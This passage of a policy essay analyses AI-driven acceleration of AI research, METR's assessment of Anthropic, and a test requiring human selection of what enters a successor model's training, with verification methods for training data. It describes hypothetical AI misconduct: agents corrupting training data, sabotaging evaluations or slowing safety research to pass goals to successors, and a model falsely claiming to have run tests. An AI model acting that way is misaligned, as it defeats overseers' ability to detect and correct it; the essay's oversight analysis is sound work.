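If g is 0.5, the terms are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the total never exceeds 2, so the feedback at most doubles the first gain. For any g below 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − g). If g is 1 or more, each round adds at least as much as the one before, and the total grows without limit as long as g stays that high.

| g | Total after ten further rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|
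| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 11 | None |
| 1.1 | 18.5 | None |

The formula leaves out how long a round takes. With g at 0.9 and a round every month, the total after two years is 9.3 times the first gain. With g at 1.1 and a round every year, it is only 3.3 times, and the slower loop needs seven years to overtake the faster one. The faster loop would probably be harder for a government to keep up with, even though its total gain is bounded. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore models three quantities separately: the gain from stronger AI to later research, the rising difficulty of further improvements, and the delay before an improvement returns as better research. Having humans choose the experiments can lengthen that delay, by the amounts calculated earlier for different kinds of run.

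### Why g and autonomy are separate

g depends on two things. The first is how much more efficient AI software becomes with additional research. Eth and Davidson of the research organisation Forethought call this r in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They define it as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If r is 1, doubling the research doubles efficiency. If r is 0.5, ideas are getting harder to find, and doubling efficiency takes four times the research.

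The other factor is m, the percentage by which research effort rises when software becomes 1% more efficient. Then g = r × m.

Under full automation, a company that doubles its software's efficiency can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so m is about 1 and the outcome depends on whether r exceeds 1. When people still do part of the work, m will often be lower, but it doesn't have to be, because a better model can also make each hour of research more productive.

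Neither r nor m measures who chooses the experiments. At one hypothetical company, researchers select every run and agents do the rest. If r is 1.5 and m is 0.8, g is 1.2, and gains compound without limit for as long as those values last. At another company, agents do everything, but r is 0.6 and m is 1, so g is 0.6 and each gain eventually grows to 2.5 times its original size. The first company has the stronger feedback, even though it passes the experiment-choice test because its researchers select the runs.

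In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define self-sustaining acceleration separately from full automation. They call an acceleration self-sustaining when AI can keep speeding up progress with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power. People can therefore stay involved, as long as their number doesn't grow. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that full automation doesn't guarantee a self-sustaining acceleration, since diminishing returns or a shortage of computing power could stop it.

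Amdahl's law partly answers the objection. If people's share of the work can't be sped up, m falls as the agents improve, and a company whose staff initially account for a tenth of each research cycle can never go more than ten times as fast, whatever g was at the start. Human involvement might therefore prevent endless acceleration, but it wouldn't prevent a tenfold speedup, and choosing experiments in batches would raise that limit.

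### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that research can speed up under human direction comes from one company, Anthropic. On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* after eleven weeks inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free model use, mostly for analysing the data.

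METR investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up was due to AI, and whether anything would soon stop it. Its staff held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and headcount, spending on agents, and staff surveys, as quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

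The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded from this and other evidence that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

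That range is wide, and the estimate depends heavily on some of METR's choices. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that the lower figure could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautions that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better by comparison.

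METR attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it calls that number very uncertain. On the simplest reading, Anthropic is progressing at 2 times the old pace and would be progressing at about 1.2 times without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but it thinks factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025. A new method can speed up progress without any feedback. For example, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

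The staff's own estimates are far higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

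A July staff note from METR (2026) shows how large the gap between the two can be. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as many lines of code as in 2024, which is consistent with two explanations. One is that coding had become at least 23 times faster, but extra code was worth little without other work, so researchers moved their time to whatever was holding them up. The other is that coding had sped up much less and the extra code was valuable.

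The most important finding for the objection is that staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, not through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarises METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. So a company seems to have roughly doubled its pace while people still directed the work. However, METR wasn't applying the experiment-choice test, and "assistance" could include agents that pick individual runs within a researcher's question. The finding therefore shows that a large acceleration doesn't require full automation, but not that one is possible when people select every experiment.

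### Anthropic's figures and the missing evidence

Anthropic had already published lower estimates. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a technical document released with the model in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. According to Infobae, METR said its own figure of 1.9 was higher than Anthropic's 1.7 because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

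A company's public figures can therefore be out of date when they appear. In the risk report it published in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a confidential version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low but still found a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was literally true of that indicator, but a legislator who read it would probably have imagined a smaller speed-up.

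METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have passed the company's early warning threshold.

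Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's staff disagreed among themselves, and they and Anthropic's researchers remain unsure how to interpret what was removed. The index result is public in enough detail to debate, but the 80% attributed to AI rests much more on METR's judgement. So does METR's finding that no significant bottleneck was likely to stop progress in the next twelve months, and METR isn't confident in that finding.

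McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that explaining what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster and so make the risks worse. That concern is reasonable, and the secrecy also benefits the company commercially. A regulator with access to the full evidence and a duty of confidentiality could check the work without revealing the details to other developers.

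### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

The pace of progress can double while g is still below 1. If a company's staff and computing power keep growing at a steady rate, feedback eventually multiplies the pace by the same 1/(1 − g) as before, so a g of 0.5 is enough to double it. If AI raised Anthropic's pace from 1.2 to 2, as the simple reading of METR's 80% implies, a g of 0.4 would account for it. The true value could be higher, since recent improvements may not yet have led to better research.

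Cunningham and colleagues estimated the loop more directly, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their calculation has three steps.

1. A model one index point better raises research productivity by some percentage, which is the unknown they most want to measure.
2. Each 1% of extra research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient. They infer this from growth rates, as efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.
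3. Each 1% of extra efficiency is worth about 0.065 index points.

For a one-point gain in a model's score to produce another, it has to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so by this calculation Anthropic would have a self-sustaining acceleration if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by that much.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close the company was using a survey from the Claude Mythos Preview system card, in which staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. They spread that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and Opus 4.8, assuming AI had helped little before then. That gives about 9% per point, or a g of roughly 0.6. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain would give about 4% per point and a g under 0.3.

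These are averages over more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues expect the percentage to be rising, and the later polls at Anthropic could suggest that it is. At 15% per point, productivity doubles in five points. If the newest internal model is less than five points ahead of Mythos 5, staff's answers, taken literally, would put the loop past the threshold. But METR had good reasons not to take them literally. The two sources also aren't fully independent, since Cunningham and one of his co-authors work at METR.

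A second method, which doesn't use surveys, assumes that a company spends its research budget efficiently, so the share it spends on running AI for research reflects how much AI contributes. Cunningham and colleagues multiply that share by a factor between 0.15 and 0.3, taken from older estimates of how model quality trades off against the computing used to run the model. To reach 15% per point, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI, and at the lower factor practically all of it. No company publishes this share. OpenAI has disclosed that the part of its research computing used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, but that part may still be small if it started from a tiny base.

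An inspector could find the current share in a company's accounts, but would need a separate measurement to learn whether people choose the experiments. A log of those choices would reveal almost nothing about g.

Even if g passes 1, it may not stay there. AI helps most with work that has a quick and reliable score, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts. Suppose training a model has two parts that each take half of the computing power, and agents can improve only one of them. If they cut the computing power for that part by a factor of ten, the total falls by a factor of 1.8, and it can't fall by more than a factor of two until somebody improves the other part. People still do the slow part of the work during such a spurt, so the laboratory could look well supervised while its pace nearly doubled.

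### What human involvement is still good for

Some researchers want people in the loop for reasons other than slowing research down. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Weston and Foerster argue that developers should build AI that does research with people, from ideas to experiments, rather than AI that improves itself alone. They expect this to be both safer and faster. A company following their advice could pass both tests and, if they are right about speed, still improve its AI faster, as the objection describes. Their proposal addresses the harm from losing human control but may well worsen the harm from speed.

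By keeping humans in charge, such a company would mainly gain an understanding of its own research. Researchers who choose experiments and discuss the results know why the new model differs from the old one, and they may notice when a result makes no sense. This understanding is harder to maintain as research speeds up. If the same staff produce results twice as fast, each person has to understand twice as much in the same time or rely on AI-written summaries for half of it. METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks doing little except trying to understand one company, and their view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as they received more detailed information. At 1.9 times the old pace, those eleven weeks contained about 21 weeks of progress at the earlier rate.

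People in charge can also stop the work, which is the only way their involvement could still gain time. Somebody has to see a reason to stop soon enough, and the company has to accept the disadvantage. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. METR's estimate mostly covers the months before that, so it can't show whether he slowed his own company. It does show that having people in charge hadn't prevented the acceleration he was worried about. Competition puts any company that stops alone at a disadvantage, and a rule about who selects the experiments doesn't change that.

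Accountability is less affected by speed, because a record can still name the person who approved a run, and investigators can question her afterwards. The prospect of being questioned may make her more careful if she has time to be. Once she approves more than she can follow, the record still identifies someone to blame but does little to prevent the harm. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that a sudden rise in capability leaves less time to put safeguards in place, and assigning blame later doesn't replace them.

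The objection succeeds against any claim that human involvement keeps AI research slow, so a legislator who fears speed would also need a rule on pace or computing power. It is weaker against the claim that involvement keeps people in control, but a rule meant to preserve control still has to account for speed. If a company's directors review its research every six months and the pace doubles, each review covers what used to be a year's progress. The directors could meet every three months instead, or the law could require a review each time the company's best internal model gains a set number of index points, so that reviews become more frequent as research speeds up.

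## Human selection of what enters the next model's training as the test

Under the loop-closure test, a company may let agents choose its experiments and run them at any speed, as long as people select what goes from one model into the next model's training. An inspector has to follow that material through a system with many parts, so the definition is easiest to state as a diagram.

### The loop as a graph

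The test can be drawn as a directed graph, which is a set of nodes connected by arrows. Each node is a model, an output, a processing step or a human decision, and an arrow means that one node affects another. The loop is closed if at least one path leads from a model's outputs to its successor's weights without passing through a human decision that could have blocked it.

Suppose a company's current model writes explanations of programming faults. A script discards the poor ones, and a researcher decides whether to use the rest to train the model's successor. The only path from the current model to the successor's weights runs through the researcher's decision, so the loop is open. To save her time, the company then changes the script so that explanations scoring above 0.9 go straight into training. This creates a second path that bypasses her, so the loop is now closed, even if she still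 reviews nine out of ten explanations.

An inspector can apply the definition by deleting every human decision from the graph and checking whether any path remains. If one does, the loop is proven closed. Proving that the loop is open is harder, because the inspector must be sure the graph shows every path, and the company itself may have missed some.

The inspector also has to judge which decisions could have kept material out of training. The person needs the authority to refuse the material, and it has to stay out of training until she acts. A veto period that can expire without her decision doesn't qualify, and neither does a review that comes after the material has been used. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which automated monitoring flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for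 another two and a half hours. If a training run takes in new material continuously, the company's only option after such a delay is to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

### Six routes to the successor

| Route | What the earlier model supplies | Where a person could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | New text, or scores that decide which existing documents stay | Before the text enters the training set |
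| Grades and rewards | Scores for the successor's attempts at tasks | Before the grader goes into use |
| Training code | Programs that load the text and adjust the weights | Before the code joins the shared codebase |
| Settings | The size of each adjustment, or the proportions of different kinds of text | Before the run starts |
| Architecture | The design of the network | Before the run starts |
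| Evaluation verdict | The judgement that one checkpoint is better than another | Before the surviving checkpoint receives more training |

A law that covered only AI-written text would miss most of the entries in this table. In *ZGCM-1*, for example, quality models and classifiers helped select the mathematical text. Where people wrote the documents, the AI output was the score used to decide which ones to keep.

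The evaluation verdict is easy to overlook because nothing the earlier model wrote needs to enter the training. In a case study in *EvoMaster* (2026), an agent trained a small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, to answer the hard science questions in the GPQA benchmark. The first version had learned to copy the instructions and gave no answers. The agent changed the format of the training data, trained again and promoted a checkpoint that answered 30% correctly, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. If another round of training had started from that checkpoint, the agent's verdict would have determined its starting weights.

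Pistillo and colleagues point out that a misaligned agent could affect its successor by corrupting data or reward models, but also by slowing down research on misalignment. Human selection of what enters training cannot prevent the second kind of influence, because a safety improvement that the agents never finish never reaches the people making the selection.

### Items, batches, rules and whole runs

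A person can select what enters the next model's training at four levels, and the level largely determines how strict the test is. Suppose the current model has written a million explanations, and checking each one takes a minute.

| What the person selects | How she does it | Her time | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single items | She reads all of them | About eight years of work | So strict that hardly any company could pass |
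| Batches | She reads 20 from each batch of 1,000, then accepts or rejects the batch | About eight weeks | Demanding but possible |
| The filtering rule | She reads 300 explanations from both sides of the cutoff, then approves the rule | Five hours | Depends on whether the rule can change |
| The whole run | She approves the training run without reading any | One meeting | Nearly empty |

Real training sets are far larger. The general training text for ZGCM-1, a small model, had about 4.2 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need roughly 100,000 years of full-time work to read it. The team instead chose the proportion of each kind of text, so a few human decisions covered the whole collection.

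Selecting the whole run requires no more of a person than the button press that would satisfy a ban on full automation. *CARE* (2026) describes a system for customer-service agents that automatically reviews past conversations, identifies what caused the errors and trains the model. The new model must then pass evaluation and deployment gates before it goes into production. A person who controls the last gate can reject the model, but she hasn't selected anything that went into it. Such approval may be worth requiring for other reasons, as a separate rule.

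Batch selection is more likely to catch a fault the more common it is. If a share f of the explanations is faulty and she reads n of them, her chance of reading at least one faulty explanation is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. When 1% are faulty and she reads 20 from each batch, that chance is 18%, so she would see no fault in most batches. Over all 1,000 batches, she would read about 200 faulty explanations and could realise that something was wrong with the source. This assumes she recognises a fault when she sees it.

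When the researcher approves a filtering rule, it matters whether the rule can change afterwards. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, distinguishes bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed external evaluator, from open-ended self-improvement, in which the system also changes the standard that defines improvement. If the researcher tests a grading model and the company then freezes it, her decision plausibly covers what the grader lets through. If the company retrains the grader every week on the current model's judgements, the rule in use is no longer the one she approved.

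A drafter could therefore accept selection by rule if the person has examined examples of what the rule admits and rejects, and if any change to the rule requires a new decision.

### Reinforcement learning with automatic grading

The strict reading of the test would prohibit most reinforcement learning, which is further training by feedback. If a company makes 1,000 updates with 4,000 attempts at mathematics problems in each, four million AI outputs affect the weights without anyone having selected a single one. The strict reading would prohibit this even though a person wrote the program that checks the answers, because no human decision comes between the attempts and the weights. Chen and colleagues describe training on self-generated data and rewards as industrial practice, and in nearly all the work they surveyed, an automatic signal guides the improvement while people audit the outcome.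 Their survey can't show how far companies go beyond what they publish, but it leaves little doubt that the method is common.

If it is enough for a person to select the rule, the same training passes the test, because a person chose the problems and the grading program. The answer is less clear when one model writes the problems and another grades the attempts. The company would then need a human decision about each model, based on the problems or grades it produces.

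### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve affected its successors through training code. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes how the company's Gemini models propose changes to a program and automated evaluators run and score each version. A database keeps the promising versions and feeds them into later prompts.

In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, the arithmetic that takes up much of a training run. This made that part of the work 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The paper states explicitly that the agent sped up the training of the model it runs on.

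The evaluators discarded weaker versions without human help, which the strictest reading of the test would forbid. When the test is applied to the finished method instead, the loop is open if an engineer had to accept the winning program before it was used in Gemini's training.

Either way, this change should matter little for control. Splitting up a multiplication differently gives the same result apart from rounding, and engineers can check this by running the old and new programs on the same numbers. The successor gets nearly the same weights sooner. A drafter could exempt code that passes this check, although someone worried about speed might object because the exemption would allow faster training runs.

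Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that, a year later, the agent had become a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips and that one of its circuit designs had gone into the silicon. Google DeepMind also lists neural-network building blocks and synthetic data generation among the agent's uses. These uses belong to the architecture and training-text routes, where AI outputs can change what a successor learns as well as how quickly it learns. But the company mentions them only in passing and doesn't claim that Gemini's training used the results.

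### A-Evolve-Training

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer case of a closed loop, in which agents at Amazon ran the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model. The aim was a high score on logic puzzles in a public Nvidia competition. In each of four rounds, eight agents worked separately. One repeated the baseline to measure random variation, and the other seven tried different changes to the data, code or settings. Another agent then read a summary of the results and rewrote the search plan for the next round. No person intervened between the writing of the starting code and the final submission.

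| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, and the agents' model ranked eighth among about 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026. The agents checked the leaderboard after each round and used it to steer the search, so part of the gain may not carry over to new puzzles, even though Shi and colleagues call the leaderboard score held-out. The researchers ran the campaign only once, on one model and one benchmark.

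In round 3, the agents raised the internal score sharply by improving the model on equation puzzles, where it had looked weakest, but the leaderboard score hardly moved. They concluded that the internal score had become misleading, and in round 4 they looked for changes that would raise the leaderboard score even if the internal score fell.

If the test requires people to select items, batches or rules, the loop is closed, because agents chose the data, code, settings and checkpoints. If approving the whole run is enough, the loop is open, because people prepared the starting code and launched the campaign.

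Even so, it was barely recursive. Every round started from the same base, which people had checked, and no winning model replaced it. Only the written search plan and a list of dead ends carried over. The test detects a path from one model to the next, but it doesn't show whether the next model contributes to a third or whether gains compound. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Peter Bentley of University College London doubts that such experiments lead to recursive self-improvement, because a system would also have to improve its own hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. A regulator who shares his view might leave single-generation experiments alone and apply the test only to models that will work on their successors.

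### What a human decision could catch

People can read training material much more easily than weights. A reviewer can examine an explanation, a grading rule or a piece of code, but after training, any fault in it is spread across billions of numbers. Supporters of the test therefore want a person to select the material before training, while someone might still recognise a fault.

Suppose the current model sometimes claims in its explanations to have run tests that it never ran. A grader from the same model family approves these explanations, and the successor learns to make such claims too. The successor then writes the explanations for the next model.

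Pistillo and colleagues describe a more serious version, which they call a misalignment cycle. An agent with unwanted goals influences training so that a more capable successor shares them, and it sabotages the evaluations that would reveal the problem. A company that selects training text carefully could still miss this if it leaves the evaluations to agents. Pistillo and colleagues say that agents at the leading companies already generate test data and environments, then summarise and analyse the findings.

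Shi and colleagues offer some practical evidence that unchecked changes accumulate. In an earlier design, specialised agents built on one another's intermediate results, as a human team would. It failed because unnoticed variation accumulated alongside the intended changes, until the agents could no longer tell which changes had helped. Starting each round from the human-checked base solved this. The failure involved noisy experiments rather than hidden goals, so it supports the test only in a general way.

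### Whether the test prohibits too much

The strict reading would cover much more than reinforcement learning. The web now contains a great deal of unlabelled AI writing, so a company could breach the test by downloading new pages. Filtering documents with a quality model would also breach it. If every developer is in breach, regulators can't use the law to separate dangerous practice from routine work, and would have to decide whom to pursue on some other basis.

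If selection by batch or by rule counted as human selection, on the conditions above, most ordinary work would be legal again. But a company could then pass the test while AI systems write the tasks, attempt them and grade the attempts, as long as a person has examined each component and nobody changes it afterwards.

The law could also depend on how reliable the check is. Chen and colleagues rank the signals that guide self-improvement, from formal verifiers such as proof checkers at the top to a model's assessment of its own work at the bottom, and observe that self-improvement has worked best with signals near the top. A legislator could allow unattended training where a proof checker or an answer key does the checking, and require human selection where a model does. This would exempt much of today's reinforcement learning from human selection. But an answer key checks only the answer.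 A program can pass every test and still contain a deliberate weakness, and training would then reinforce the behavior that produced it.

Another difficulty is that the graph gives only a yes-or-no answer, so one unguarded path closes the loop whether it carries ten documents or ten billion. Kayla Blomquist of the University of Oxford, commenting in Live Science on a five-level scheme for self-improving systems, expected "a gradual handover of responsibility rather than a single moment". An inspector could track such a handover by recording what share of the training text or updates arrives by unguarded paths, and the law could limit that share. But volume is a poor guide to influence, because one line of training code can affect every update.

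These replies support a version of the test, but not the plain wording that AI outputs may not enter training without human selection. A statute that used this wording without specifying the level at which humans must select would either outlaw standard methods or, if a court counted approval of the whole run as selection, prohibit almost nothing.

### Ideas that people carry

A researcher asks a model how to improve its successor, likes the answer and writes the code herself. The model's suggestion affects the successor's weights only because she chose to use it, so the company passes the test. It would still pass if AI had come up with every idea in the new design.

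The definition of recursive improvement in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* requires only that the improvements of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. A team that adopts its model's best suggestions every week would still meet this definition.

The omission is easier to defend if the concern is control. The researcher had to understand the idea well enough to turn it into code, and a suggestion of a few sentences has much less room for a hidden trait than a million training examples. The suggestion could still steer her toward a design that is hard to monitor, so there is reason to care who chooses the experiments too. The defence weakens if she passes the idea to an agent and merges its code unread. The code is a separate output that someone also has to select.

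### Selecting without understanding

A person who selects what enters training may catch very little if she sees only a score. In A-Evolve-Training, a manager who relied on the internal score would have approved round 3. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports similar cases from a review of 114 self-improvement studies. In one, a model's own judge accepted more and more of the model's outputs while the model's accuracy on hidden answers stayed the same. In another, changes to a robot's skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the task. The paper also cites experiments in which up to 20.7% of the promotions under existing evaluation methods were false. A method designed for the reuse of test data reduced that share to zero without adding a human reviewer.

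An independent check may therefore matter more than a human one. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) calls a loop epistemically closed to the extent that its training targets, evaluators and evidence come from the same model family, with no independent signal of correctness. By that definition, a loop in which a person approves whatever a related model rates highly can still be closed, while a fully automated loop can be open if its signal comes from a scientific instrument or a proof checker. The agents in A-Evolve-Training had an outside score from the leaderboard, which is how they noticed that their internal score was misleading.

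But an independent signal detects only what it measures. A leaderboard of logic puzzles wouldn't reveal that a model falsely claims to have run tests, and somebody has to think to check for that. The better reply to the objection is to keep the human decision and require that the person see some evidence the model's own family didn't produce, such as raw examples or results on tasks not used in the selection.

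A regulator could also measure whether the human selection works. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting known flaws in agents' work and counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. US airport security does something similar when it projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of this kind for human reviewers at AI companies, and they warn that people who suspect a test may be more alert than usual. For the loop-closure test, an inspector could plant 100 faulty explanations in batches headed for training. If 90 got through, the selection would be providing very little protection, even though a human made the decision.

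## Tracing AI outputs in training data

To enforce the loop-closure test, an inspector has to establish whether an AI model produced the material in a training run, and whether a person with the power to exclude that material decided to include it. AI-written text and models trained on it can carry traces of the text's origin, but not of the person's decision. Only the company's records can show that decision, so much of the inspector's work is checking whether those records are complete and true.

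### Internal records

Suppose a company's current model has written 50,000 explanations of software bugs for its successor's training data. A useful record of that batch would contain five entries.

| Entry | Example | How an inspector could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A hash of the batch | Compute the hash again from the files used in training |
| Source | The model's name and version, and the date | Look for the same text in the logs of that model's outputs |
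| Filter | Version 12, cutoff 0.9, 31,000 kept | Run the filter again on the original 50,000 |
| Decision | The reviewer's name, the time, and the items she opened | Interview her |
| Use | The training run and the step at which the batch went in | Compare with the run's own log |

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing a single letter changes the code completely, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same code. If the company signs its list of hashes and deposits the list with a regulator before training, it can't quietly replace a document afterwards.

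Hashes take little storage. A common type is 32 bytes long, so the hashes of a billion documents fit on a phone. The company can also hash them in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash covers the whole collection. To prove later that a particular document was in the collection, the company needs only to produce that document and about 30 hashes, and the other documents stay confidential.

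Software for such records exists, but most of the training it covers is simpler than a language model's. *TAIBOM* (2025) describes signed, versioned dataset records that include licences and timestamps, and also covers code, weights and settings. *AIBoMGen* (2026) generates signed records during training, so an engineer doesn't have to write them later, but the prototype handles only tables and images.

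A hash proves only that a file hasn't changed. If an engineer labels AI-written text as bought from a publisher, the system will sign the false label. An inspector could sample supposedly human-written documents and ask for invoices or web addresses. For text from the web, an honest label will often be "unknown". *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that large-scale web collection strips images and other material of their context, which is difficult to reconstruct once the model exists.

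### Checking that the declared data produced the model

A company could keep perfect records of one dataset and train on another. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to detect this. The company hands over a transcript of the run, containing the data, code, settings and checkpoints saved during training. The inspector then applies three main checks.

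1. Retraining: start from one checkpoint, train on the data declared for the next stretch, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Small differences are normal because chips round numbers differently.
2. Memory: a model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than comparable new text, and this advantage fades. If a checkpoint shows no advantage on the data declared for the stretch before it, the company probably didn't use that data.
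3. Order: the company must derive the random order of its documents from the documents' own hashes. Otherwise it could craft or arrange documents so that training appears to lead to weights it had obtained in some other way.

The order check fixes a weakness in an older scheme, Proof-of-Learning. *SciCheck* (2026) recounts that attackers could forge Proof-of-Learning logs with less computation than honest training requires.

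Choi and colleagues tested their checks mainly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights. The memory and order checks used 1.3% as much computing as the original training. They work well against a company that claims data it never used, but a company that breached the loop-closure test would usually be hiding data it had added. The memory check can't find hidden data, because the inspector doesn't know which texts to try. Retraining a stretch of the run can reveal it, even when it makes up 5% of that stretch, provided the inspector picks the right one. If a company slipped AI-written text into one of the GPT-2 run's 18 stretches, an inspector who retrained two at random would have an 11% chance of finding it, rising to 76% if the text were spread over nine.

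Later work has made cheating harder. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) adds a signed entry to a record at every update of the weights. Each entry contains a hash of the data and compressed fingerprints of the weights before and after the update, and is linked to the previous entry so that none can be removed unnoticed. A verifier reruns a few randomly chosen updates and can ask whether the run included a given document. On models of up to about two billion weights, training took at most 1.19 times as long. The practical version assumes that the company cannot tamper with a concealed program that signs the entries, which is a strong assumption for a leading AI laboratory.

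Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, address the rounding problem by measuring how much honest reruns differ across chips and treating larger differences as violations. Random checks added 14.3% computing overhead and wrongly rejected honest training at most 1.1% of the time. None of the attacks they tried succeeded against this method, whereas an adaptive attack defeated the memory-based approach and two other methods in at least one setting each.

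Reinforcement learning, where AI outputs enter training most directly, is the hardest case. The order check requires a dataset that exists before training, and OVIG requires a dataset and schedule declared in advance, but in reinforcement learning the model generates its attempts during training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that the problem may be solvable, but notes that researchers have done only limited experiments on such methods. It also describes rerunning a model on a random sample of its recorded inputs, which an inspector could use to check that a given checkpoint produced the logged attempts.

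All of this normally requires showing an inspector the company's most valuable data. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid that by showing that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. *ZKPROV* (2025) uses such proofs to tie a model to an approved dataset while keeping the contents secret. Proving every step of training takes much more computation, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes that work as still limited to definitions and prototypes.

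A company might also document one run and carry out another in secret. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes accounting for all the work done in a data centre, so that the declared jobs add up to its full capacity and leave none for a hidden run. The hardware to do this securely isn't ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that checking training transcripts against logs from sampled chips still requires research and development.

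### Traces of watermarked text

A watermark can sometimes show who wrote the documents in a dataset, which even a perfect match between the dataset and a model can't do. A language model often has several equally good choices for the next word. A watermarked model chooses among them using a secret key and the preceding few words, and anyone with the key can test a text for the resulting pattern.

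A model trained on watermarked text picks up a faint preference for the word choices the watermark favors. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) had one Llama model write 100,000 instructions with answers, then trained another Llama model on mixtures of watermarked and unmarked examples. With access to the second model's internal predictions, they found a trace when 5% of the text was watermarked, and chance would produce a trace that strong less than once in 100,000 tests. With access only to the model's answers, they needed about 10%. If they had copies of the watermarked texts, 1% was enough in both cases. More training on human-written text weakened the trace but didn't remove it.

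An inspector with access to the weights and the key would be in the favourable position. However, the experiment covered fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on examples totalling only about 14 million tokens. It doesn't show whether the same percentage would be detectable after initial training on trillions of tokens.

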